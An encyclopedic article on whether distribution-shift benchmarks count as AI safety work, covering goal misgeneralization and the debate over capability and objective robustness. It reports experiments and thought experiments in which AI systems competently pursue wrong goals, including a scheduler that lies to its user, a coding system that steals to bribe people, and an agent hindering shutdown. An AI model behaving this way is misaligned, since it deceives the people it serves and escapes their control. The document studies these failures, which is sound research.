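# Whether capability robustness benchmarks count as AI safety work: the replies to the critique

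## Distribution-shift benchmarks and the two ways a system can fail under shift

A distribution-shift benchmark tests a machine-learning system on data deliberately unlike its training data. Researchers built many of these benchmarks between 2016 and 2022, and some presented their work as a contribution to AI safety. Critics in the alignment community, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, doubt that description. They doubt it because they distinguish a system that stops working in new conditions from one that keeps working but pursues the wrong goal.

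### Training data, deployment and shift

A machine-learning system learns from examples drawn from a training distribution, which describes which cases occur, how often, and which features tend to appear together. Deployment is the use of the finished system on whatever cases arise. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases in deployment.

Suppose a program is trained to label photographs of animals, and all its training pictures of cows show them in Alpine pastures. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) uses this case as an illustration, noting that the program will typically fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A rule that relied on the green background worked on every training picture, so training did not require the program to separate the animal from the grass.

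*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes distribution shift as a change in a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or countries. Each domain d has its own data distribution P_d. The training distribution is a weighted sum, P_train = Σ q_d P_d, and the test distribution is the same kind of sum with different weights. If the test domains had zero weight in training, the system faces domains it has never seen. If only the proportions change, a group that was rare in training may matter much more in testing. A shift can also result from the system's own behavior. For example, an agent that gets better at a video game reaches parts of the game it never saw when it played badly.

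### The benchmarks of 2016 to 2022

The five main types of test from this period are now history, and the scores below belong to the models of the time.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage (fog, blur, JPEG compression and so on) at five severities each to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each kind of damage, the benchmark adds up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The score is the mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7, so its error rates on damaged pictures were, on average, roughly three quarters of AlexNet's.

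That is an average over damage not aimed at the classifier, whereas worst-case tests assume an attacker. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. In one standard setting, an alteration may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy can't be computed exactly for networks of useful size, so the benchmark runs four automated attacks in sequence and counts the images still labelled correctly under all four, which gives an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the leading entry at the time labelled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and at most 66.56% under attack.

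In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs. They downloaded images from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and hand-picked 7,500 clear ones from the rest. The score is plain accuracy. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got about 2%, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more on normal images of the same 200 classes. Some of that drop comes from the selection, which kept only pictures that a similar network had misclassified. The pictures are still a fair test, since the team estimated human accuracy on them, using graduate students, at about 90%.

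WILDS covers shifts between real sites, in ten datasets that Koh and colleagues assembled with specialists in each field. One contains tissue samples from five hospitals. A model that detected tumours with 93.2% accuracy on new samples from its training hospitals managed 70.3% on samples from a hospital outside its training data. The performance measure varies with the application. For a toxic-comment filter, it is accuracy on the worst-served demographic group, which was 56.0%, compared with 92.2% on average. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops and left out real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, though they list them. WILDS is therefore good evidence that shift can do serious damage, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

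In the remaining type of benchmark, a system earns credit for flagging unfamiliar input. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the name "out-of-distribution detection" for this task in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They used the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer as a score for familiarity. They then measured the chance that a random familiar example scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. This measure is called AUROC, and 50% is no better than chance while 100% is perfect. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 95% when the unfamiliar examples were photographs of scenes. Taken at face value, though, the probabilities were misleading. When a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, it assigned its top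 answer a probability of 91% on average.

Hendrycks and Gimpel made the link to safety early, writing that estimating when a model is in error is of great concern to AI safety. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) later listed robustness, monitoring (which includes detecting unfamiliar input) and alignment as three separate problems among the field's four.

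### Failing incompetently and failing competently

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

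The agent still functioned, and its reward had been correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes of the same case that the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin. Writing down the wrong reward is a different problem, which that paper calls goal misspecification. Here, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward throughout training, but after the shift they required different behavior.

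This is goal misgeneralization, a failure under shift in which the system competently pursues an unintended goal. In a capability failure, the system acts incompetently, as when the CoinRun agent dies or gets stuck before it reaches either the coin or the end of the level. Capability robustness is how well a system stays competent under distribution shift, and objective robustness is how well it keeps pursuing the intended goal.

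Koch and colleagues counted the two failures separately in a further experiment. They trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of cases, then tested them all with the coin always placed at random. The share of runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin fell as random placement became more common in training.

Even a small game-playing network can have a goal in this sense. A system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, whether or not anything inside the system represents the goal. Without the condition about prediction, one could say that an agent stuck in a corner had the goal of being there, and no system would ever count as incompetent.

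Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the definition stricter and extended it beyond reinforcement learning. On their account the failure has occurred if, in the new setting,

- the system's capabilities include those needed for the intended goal,
- its behaviour does not fit the intended goal, and
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

"Capable" here means that a little tuning, through a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would get the system to do the task well. They call this definition provisional.

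One of their examples involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum containing them. The model behaved as intended with one or three unknowns. But when asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user had told it the value of 6. It had learned something like "ask at least one question first". The definition therefore covers trivial cases as well as any dangerous ones.

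### Robustness as two quantities

People usually talk about robustness as a single quantity, how much of a system's performance survives the move to new data. Mikulik proposed two axes instead in *2-D Robustness*, a short 2019 note that grew out of work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on learned systems that themselves search for ways to meet an objective. The axes are "something like" capabilities and alignment, and a system can do well or badly on each independently. He concluded that more robustness is not always good.

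In an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the outset. During training, an expert bot visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then change the test conditions in two ways. The two results, together with the outcome they had hoped for and the case that is hardest to observe, make up the four combinations.

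| | Robust objective | Fragile objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust capability** | The intended result. Paired with a bot that takes a wrong order, the agent would notice the penalties, stop following and find the right order itself. | Goal misgeneralization. The agent actually followed the wrong bot skilfully round the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty. |
| **Fragile capability** | Capability failure. The system still aims at the right thing and cannot bring it off. | Capability failure again, in a system that would have aimed at the wrong thing had it been able to aim at anything. |

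Behaviour alone often cannot distinguish the two cases in the bottom row, so only three of the four combinations can be told apart. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and its behaviour did not show which goal it would otherwise have pursued. The stricter definition settles the classification by stipulation, counting any system that cannot carry out the intended goal as a capability failure, whatever else is true of it.

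Sometimes we know a system's objective from its code. In the discussion under Mikulik's note, one commenter pointed to robots that plan by searching for actions that score well on a hand-written reward. In a new setting, such a robot may do badly because the search is too hard for it. Its objective has not changed, so this is a clear case of fragile capability with a robust objective.

Other participants doubted that the split could be made clean in general. If a system's planning is flawed, an observer who assumes flawless planning will infer a strange goal from its behaviour, and there is no principled way to divide the blame between the planning and the goal. The reply was that in practice people regularly tell incompetence from misalignment, and that with a neural network one can test the difference by fine-tuning it or changing the prompt. This seems right for most of the examples above,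 though it is a weaker claim than the diagram with two independent axes suggests. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an overlap between the two kinds of failure in agents that set themselves intermediate targets. Judging whether a target is reachable takes competence, and an agent that judges better adopts fewer bad targets, so one improvement reduces both kinds of failure.

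Mikulik himself raised the other difficulty, which is measurement. The single quantity is easy to measure by scoring the system on the intended objective with familiar data and again with unfamiliar data, then taking the difference. He had no obvious way to measure each axis separately. One commenter proposed inferring a goal from the system's behaviour in the new setting, training a fresh system until it does equally well on that goal, and using the number of training steps to measure the first system's competence.

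### Changing names

The terms have changed over time. Hubinger coined "objective robustness", and Koch and colleagues called the CoinRun result an "objective robustness failure" in 2021. By 2022 Langosco's group was calling the same thing "goal misgeneralization", a name Shah and colleagues also adopted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) paired it with "capability misgeneralization". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses its own term, "competent errors", and gives the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight by credit card but picks the wrong destination. The paper recommended that robustness research address such errors, so the people who built the benchmarks were familiar with the idea.

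The two-part vocabulary is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines goal misgeneralization and calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every distribution shift. Its example is a weather-reporting system whose wind gauge has jammed at zero. Once it learns of the fault, a robustly capable system stops reporting calm and estimates the wind from its other readings. This usage is narrower than Mikulik's because "optimal" refers to the training objective. The CoinRun agent that runs expertly past the coin therefore isn't robustly capable under the paper's definition, although it has robust capabilities in Mikulik's sense.

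Critics say that distribution-shift benchmarks measure only whether a system stays competent under shift, and so miss the more dangerous case of a system that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Defenders reply that incompetence under shift already hurts people, and that nobody can justifiably claim a system will behave well unless it is robustly competent. They add that learned models used to judge other systems must themselves be robust.

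## The case against counting these benchmarks as safety work

The critique contains four separate claims. Different people hold them, with different degrees of confidence, and a reply can refute one without refuting the others.

- A distribution-shift score does not show which goal a system pursues (the measurement claim).
- Capability failures cause only accidents, while competent pursuit of a wrong goal can do far worse (the severity claim).
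- More capability robustness can raise risk if the goal is wrong (the direction claim).
- Capability failures will shrink as models grow, without special safety work (the scale claim).

The full case against the benchmarks goes further than most of the researchers behind these claims did. They were drawing a distinction and did not object to robustness research itself. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues call existing work on generalization under distribution shift "largely complementary" to their own. They suggest that one of its methods, training a model to rely on features that stay predictive across several environments, might help an agent learn what its reward depends on.

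### What a high score leaves open

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran past the coin, as a benchmark for how well trained agents generalize. A program builds each level from a numerical seed, so new levels never run out, and they vary widely in difficulty. But the coin is at the far right of every level, so an agent that heads for the coin always scores the same as one that heads for the right-hand end.

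Koch and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels of this kind for 200 million time steps, and it reliably reached the coin. Its goal became clear only when they moved the coin.

The agent's competence hid its wrong goal for a reason that applies beyond this game. Koch and colleagues list three conditions for the failure: training must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that transfer, some proxy (a stand-in goal) must track the reward during training, and the proxy and the reward must later diverge. CoinRun's designers varied the hazards, which pushed the agent to learn jumping and dodging in general instead of memorising routes, but they did not vary the coin's position. New levels therefore tested how well the agent jumped and dodged, but not where it was trying to go.

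One can object that nothing in training indicated that the coin mattered. Koch and colleagues accept this but reply that the ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. In another experiment, which shows the ambiguity more clearly, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the designers wanted gems or yellow things, and the training data fit both goals.

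A raw score can also make a wrong goal look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. Taken alone, that figure suggests an agent whose goal is the coin and that fails about two times in five. But a crude program that only moves right, with or without a jump, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because many coins lie along its path. The researchers thought it plausible that the other 3.63 points came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also looked at the agent's behavior, and in one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Two of the researchers worked for a company whose proprietary remedy the paper presents, but the comparison with the crude program does not depend on that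 remedy.

Even "get to the right-hand end" was an imprecise description of the goal. The agent in the experiment by Koch and colleagues had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. "Keep moving right" therefore fits the actor better than "reach the wall". The two goals produce the same behavior on ordinary levels, even with the coin moved, so the researchers needed a second purpose-built shift, the permeable wall, to distinguish them.

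Friedl and colleagues have proved a general result of this kind. Suppose that a training objective U and a rival objective Ũ have the same set of optimal policies in every training setting, but that in some other setting every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad by the standard of U. An agent that acts optimally for Ũ everywhere is then also optimal for U in the training settings, so a training procedure that may return any agent optimal for U in those settings may return this one. In the other setting, the agent remains fully competent but does very badly by the standard of U. The proof shows that this can happen but gives no probability that it will.

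So a misdirected agent would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up of settings in which U and Ũ agree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels on which the proxy and the true goal diverge "distinguishing" levels. The worrying case is an agent that sees almost no distinguishing levels in training and almost nothing else in deployment. If only 1% of a benchmark's levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most about one percentage point of its success rate, which is easy to mistake for noise.

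However, a few distinguishing levels in training can greatly reduce wrong-goal failures. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the CoinRun results to the alignment community. A reader commenting on its chart estimated that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of cases during training cut the frequency of the wrong-goal failure to a third, and noticed that capability failures became more frequent. A single success rate would have combined these opposite changes. Shah and colleagues also tried more varied training on CoinRun and found that it prevented goal misgeneralization.

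The measurement claim is the best supported of the four, with a demonstration, a replication and a proof behind it, but it should not be stated too broadly. Moving the coin is itself a distribution shift, and the agent's reward fell when the researchers moved it, so a test with the right shift does reveal that something is wrong. The score does not show which kind of failure occurred, and formal methods for telling the two kinds apart are still at an early stage. Choosing the right shift is also difficult, because a designer must already suspect which proxy the system has learned.

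### Accidents and worse than accidents

In a set of slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues compared capability failure with goal misgeneralization. For the capability failure, they changed the contrast of the agent's input images, much as corruption benchmarks degrade photographs. The threat that concerned them was goal misgeneralization, which they summed up as "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal".

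The 2021 paper makes the severity claim twice, first with a qualification and then without one. In the introduction, Koch and colleagues call the wrong-goal failure "potentially more dangerous", because a capable agent can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while the only risks from capability failure are "accidents due to its incompetence". A few paragraphs later, they write that other failures can do only limited damage, at worst an accident such as a self-driving car failing to brake. The 2022 version restores the qualification with the phrase "potentially more severe".

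The reasoning is that very bad outcomes often take many correct steps to reach, and a system that has stopped working is unlikely to take all of them by chance. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik gives the example of a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective, which might hinder people who try to shut it down if its skills carry over to that situation. He says only that this kind of failure "seems in general more dangerous".

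Limited experimental evidence suggests that competent pursuit of a wrong goal can be worse than incompetence. In the sphere-visiting world of Shah and colleagues, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually end with a reward of 0 or 1, while an agent that skilfully followed a misleading bot ended far below zero. This ordering depends on the game's penalty for each wrong sphere. CoinRun has no such penalty, so an agent that runs past the coin scores zero, the same as one that dies in the lava. CoinRun therefore shows that an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal, but it provides no evidence that this is worse than incompetence.

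For larger harms, Shah and colleagues rely on thought experiments. In one, an AI scheduler is trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user liked to meet friends in restaurants. It learns to book restaurants, although the intended goal was to arrange meetings wherever she prefers. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the system uses its conversational skill to talk her out of it, falsely telling her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. A scheduler that simply broke would have left her to set up the video call herself. In a more extreme story, a superhuman programming system pursues human approval of its code and steals billions of dollars to pay for bribes. They consider that story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

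The claim also has institutional support. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be "significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment", and they focus their strategy on the latter two. Mistakes in their sense overlap heavily with capability failures. They reason that mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, including testing, can drastically reduce them. This argument differs from the one about arbitrarily bad states, and it gives critics of benchmarks less support because it assumes that somebody does the testing.

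Neither argument shows that a capability failure must be small. What a blundering system controls limits the damage it can do, but it may control a lot. Wrong goals are also not usually disastrous, as with the language model that asked "What's 6?" The claim is most convincing as a comparison of worst cases. It is unknown how often the bad cases would arise, and Shah and colleagues say that their examples are little help in estimating this because they built many of them to exhibit the failure.

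### When competence makes things worse

The severity claim compares two failures, and the direction claim adds that fixing one can make the other worse. Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* says only that it "may be the case" that we would prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe a mechanism in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Their example is a planner with two learned parts. A transition model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a proposed action, and a reward model predicts how much reward each state will bring. To choose an action, the planner

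1. generates many possible sequences of actions,
2. uses the transition model to predict where each sequence would lead,
3. uses the reward model to add up the reward along the way, and
4. refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals.

If the transition model works badly in an unfamiliar setting, the planner's predictions are wrong and its plans fail. This is a capability failure, and a better transition model would probably reduce it. But if the reward model is also systematically biased, better predictions help the planner reach the states that the reward model scores too highly. The paper concludes that the improvement "could actually increase goal misgeneralization", and that measures which normally help generalization may be useless or harmful in such a case. It presents this as a possibility and reports no experiment on it.

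An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close. In a simple grid world, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The agent learns as it acts, with no separate training phase. At first it chops too clumsily to deplete the forest, and the world usually holds ten trees. As it improves, its reward climbs until it has cleared every tree in most copies of the world, and then its reward falls to almost nothing for a long period. Eventually the agent learns to leave the trees alone when few remain, so more learning does solve the problem, but only because the trees can grow back. When the minimum regrowth rate is set to zero, the agent wipes out the trees permanently.

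How likely must a wrong goal be before extra competence does more harm than good? The calculation below is an original illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let q be the chance that a system has a wrong goal, and e the rate at which it behaves incompetently under shift. Let h be the harm from incompetence, and H the harm from a competent system with a wrong goal. Then

expected harm = (1 − q)eh + q(1 − e)H

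The first term covers systems that have the right goal but blunder, and the second covers systems that have a wrong goal and don't blunder. Lowering e shrinks the first term at a rate of (1 − q)h and enlarges the second at a rate of qH, so it reduces expected harm only if (1 − q)h is greater than qH, or equivalently if q < h/(h + H). If H is a thousand times h, the break-even value of q is 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

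The table sets h at 1 and H at 1,000, and cuts the rate of incompetence from 10% to 1%.

| Chance of a wrong goal (q) | Expected harm when e = 10% | Expected harm when e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 9.10 | 9.91 |

If one system in a hundred has a wrong goal, a tenfold cut in incompetence raises expected harm by about 9%. The break-even chance of a wrong goal, above which greater competence raises expected harm, is very sensitive to the assumed severity. If a competent system with a wrong goal does only ten times as much harm as an incompetent system with the right goal, the break-even chance is about 9%, and most people would find it much easier to believe that a system falls below that. The claim that greater competence raises expected harm therefore depends mostly on the claim about severity.

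The formula assumes that a goal is either right or wrong in the way that causes harm H, so harmless oddities like asking "What's 6?" do not count towards q. It also assumes that a competent system with the right goal does no harm, and neither does an incompetent system with a wrong one. If an incompetent system with a wrong goal also causes harm h, the break-even value becomes h/H, which is almost the same. The formula further assumes that systems with wrong goals are incompetent as often as the others, and that nobody notices a wrong goal in time to switch the system off. It holds the amount of use fixed and ignores any benefit from a system that works.

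The most doubtful assumption is that q stays the same when e falls. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes agents in which one improvement reduces both kinds of failure. Even a modest side effect like this is enough to reverse the result. In the bottom row of the table, the cut in incompetence has no net effect if it also lowers the chance of a wrong goal from 1% to about 0.92%. Whether the direction claim holds for a particular technique therefore depends on how the technique affects the system's goal, which a robustness score does not measure.

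The claim is also limited as a guide to action. Expected harm in the formula changes linearly with e, so above the break-even point it is lowest when e is 100%, meaning the system always fails under shift. Nobody has a reason to deploy such a system. If a wrong goal is likely and would be very harmful, the sensible course is to withhold the system and work on its goal rather than deliberately keep it fragile.

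### What growth might fix anyway

The claim about scale has the least support. It comes from a commenter on *2-D Robustness*, who says "we might also expect" capability failures to go away with scale and alignment failures to get worse. The commenter concludes that knowing which kind of failure one faces helps in judging how important and neglected a line of research is. On this view, robustness researchers may be working on a real problem that scaling would solve anyway.

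The comment's second prediction is disputed even among authors who worry about wrong goals. Koch and colleagues suggest that when the true reward is hard to predict, a large model may be less prone to learning the wrong goal because it can model the reward better. Shah and colleagues mention scale among the general remedies for robustness failures, but leave its effect on goal misgeneralization to future work. Ngo and colleagues are less hopeful. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, they argue that a highly capable model may well understand what its developers wanted, but that training selects for high reward and simplicity, and neither guarantees that the model adopts that goal.

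The case against the benchmarks requires only the first prediction, that robustness scores rise with general capability, which can be tested empirically. If the prediction is right, the direction claim is somewhat weaker, because researchers can hardly add much risk by removing, at most somewhat sooner, failures that were about to disappear anyway. A critic who makes both claims about the same research has to explain how it can be both unnecessary and dangerous.

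## The reply that harm from incompetence is a safety problem

One can accept the critics' distinction between the two failures and still deny that it determines what counts as safety work. According to this reply, safety concerns harm, and harm does not depend on what the system was trying to do. A car that hits a pedestrian because it misreads the road can injure her as badly as one that hits her while competently pursuing the wrong goal.

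### Accidents defined by their results

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave machine-learning researchers a definition on these lines. An accident happens when a designer had some objective or task in mind, but the system deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The definition mentions the designer's intention and the outcome, and leaves out any goal the system itself may have. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong:

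- The designer wrote down the wrong objective.
- The designer knew the right objective but could not afford to check it often, so the system extrapolated badly from a few samples.
- The designer wrote down the right objective, but the system decided badly because its training data were inadequate or its model was not expressive enough.

Amodei and colleagues classify distribution shift as a problem in which the objective is right but the learning is inadequate. In their example, the strategies a fictional robot learns for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. They worry particularly about bad decisions that are silent and unpredictable, the problem that out-of-distribution detection tries to solve.

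This scheme predates the CoinRun experiment and fits it awkwardly. The reward in CoinRun was correct, which would put the failure in the same group as distribution shift. But the paper describes that group as cases where the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, and an agent that heads for the right-hand wall would run past the coin even if it knew where the coin was. The 2016 definition of an accident covers both failures, although the paper's scheme has no clear place for goal misgeneralization.

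*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) later built on the same idea. It calls preventing harm the central objective of AI safety, and lists both robustness to distribution shift and alignment among the qualities that make a system safe to use.

### The robustness agenda of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the idea into a research programme in the robustness chapter of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Half of the chapter deals with attackers and half with rare events, which the paper calls long-tail events or, when extreme and outside past experience, Black Swans. A stop sign, for example, may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should sometimes disregard one, such as when it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Each case is rare, but a mistake in any of them can kill someone.

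The paper's largest example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and, by the paper's account, wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. This is useful evidence that blunders don't always stay small, because the damage came from many systems reacting to one another. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, since the paper does not say that the trading programs were learned models.

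The authors wanted harder tests than the existing ones. They asked for

- extreme shifts that are difficult even for people,
- simulated data that reproduce the structure of real rare events,
- interactive environments in which a system's outputs change its surroundings, or random shocks alter them irreversibly, and
- attacks that a person could see, or whose form the defender doesn't know in advance, in place of the usual tiny changes to an image.

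They also wanted models that adapt after deployment. They considered human performance too low a standard, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people cope with rare, extreme events.

The paper says that safety research should focus on problems that greater capability makes worse, or that are otherwise likely to become harder during the decade. This definition makes the agenda depend on the scale claim, because a capability failure that disappears as models grow would not qualify. The paper answers that long-tail robustness may get harder, since future systems will operate in larger and more connected environments with more feedback loops. That is a forecast about where people will use the systems, so a rising score on a fixed benchmark doesn't refute it.

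Hendrycks gave the shortest version of this reply in a comment on the paper in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research: "It's hard to be safe without high reliability." He doubted that systems would be highly reliable even by the time they were superhuman in important respects. As evidence, he cited classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They had long since mastered typical digits, but none was yet reliable on atypical inputs.

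In the same comment, Hendrycks went further and wrote that if a powerful optimizing agent becomes unreliable in a novel situation, it "could start heavily optimizing the wrong thing". He connected this with competent errors. If true, this would answer the severity claim directly, because unreliability could then lead to the failure that critics fear most. But he didn't describe a mechanism or cite an experiment.

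### Hazards in a car with nothing broken

Engineers faced a similar question about cars. ISO 26262, the older standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, covers malfunctions and is based on the assumption that a system is safe if it does what its designers intended. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the standard's definitions: safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm is physical injury or damage to persons.

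A camera-based braking system can work exactly as built and still fail to detect a pedestrian in fog. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote a second standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). According to its introduction, some systems can behave hazardously even without the faults covered by the older standard. The introduction gives three example causes: inability to perceive the environment correctly, lack of robustness to varying sensor input or diverse conditions, and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. It adds that these matter particularly for systems that use machine learning.

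The standard groups driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. In outline, the engineers

1. look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour,
2. thereby move scenarios from "unknown and hazardous" to "known and hazardous",
3. change the design or restrict its use until the known scenarios are acceptably safe, and
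4. estimate whether the remaining risk, including the risk from scenarios nobody has found, is low enough for release.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown hazardous kind. A distribution-shift benchmark is one way to find such inputs. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) cites the standard as background to its work on detecting unfamiliar input. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an object detector that misses too many obstacles as an example of what the standard covers.

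ISO 21448 is good evidence that a mature branch of safety engineering treats lack of robustness as a safety problem. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it applies much better to tests for fog, blur or a new location than to RobustBench's deliberate attacks, which belong with security.

Vehicle engineers also treat a hazardous manoeuvre as their concern whether it came from poor perception or a wrong goal. A car that competently pursued the wrong goal would come under "unexpected behaviour due to decision making", and would be as much a safety problem as one with poor perception. But the definition of risk includes severity, so a critic can accept the standard and still argue that wrong goals deserve most of the attention because their worst cases are much worse. The reply shows that robustness work belongs to safety, but not how large a share of safety effort it should get.

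The main international survey of AI risks, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also counts capability failures as a safety risk but largely keeps the critics' distinction. It places "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" next to each other under risks from malfunctions. Its table of reliability problems includes failure on unfamiliar inputs, such as misclassifying images when the lighting or context changes. It treats loss of control separately, as a set of hypothetical scenarios that would require much greater capabilities than present systems have, and says that misaligned goals make it more likely.

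Bengio and colleagues also give a mixed answer on whether reliability is improving by itself. Systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, and many kinds of failure had become less likely. But they still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks, and no combination of methods made them reliable enough for critical uses. Bengio and colleagues expect failures by agents, which act without a person approving each step, to do more damage because people have fewer chances to intervene.

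### Robustness as a way to recruit researchers

Hendrycks also argued that working on near-term problems would help recruit researchers to safety. In the same newsletter comment, he said that making machine learning safe would take thousands of researchers, and that more than a third of the field should work on safety. He thought research agendas focused only on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, would not attract enough of them. He planned to win researchers over with interesting problems and professional prestige instead of "alignment philosophy arguments".

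The 2021 paper followed this plan. Hendrycks said it avoided the term "AGI" and kept existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future) implicit so as not to alienate readers. He later repeated the point in a series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, explaining that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and more likely to be adopted. He also thought researchers who had ignored existing risks would be harder to persuade about unfamiliar ones.

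A funder who fully accepts the measurement claim could still have reason to pay for robustness benchmarks if they bring able people into safety work who later move on to harder problems. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Hendrycks gave no figures. The argument would also apply to any other attractive problem that drew in the same people, so it can't show that a robustness score measures something relevant to safety.

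The argument also assumes part of what critics dispute. Hendrycks wanted the alignment community to welcome people working on problems "useful for both near- and long-term safety", and gave work on adversaries as his example. Someone who believes the direction claim will doubt that such work helps long-term safety, and will see a drawback in recruiting thousands of people to make systems more competent.

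### A reliable part in an unsafe system

Engineers who agree that safety concerns harm raise a different objection. Reliability engineering manages the risk of equipment failure. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) describes it as closely linked with safety engineering, but the two are distinct. Nancy Leveson, who developed methods for analysing industrial accidents using control theory, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, so a system can be dangerous even when every component meets its specification.

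Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, apply this view to AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have instead traced the failures to flaws in the requirements, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor. For the same reason, the US aviation regulator certifies whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

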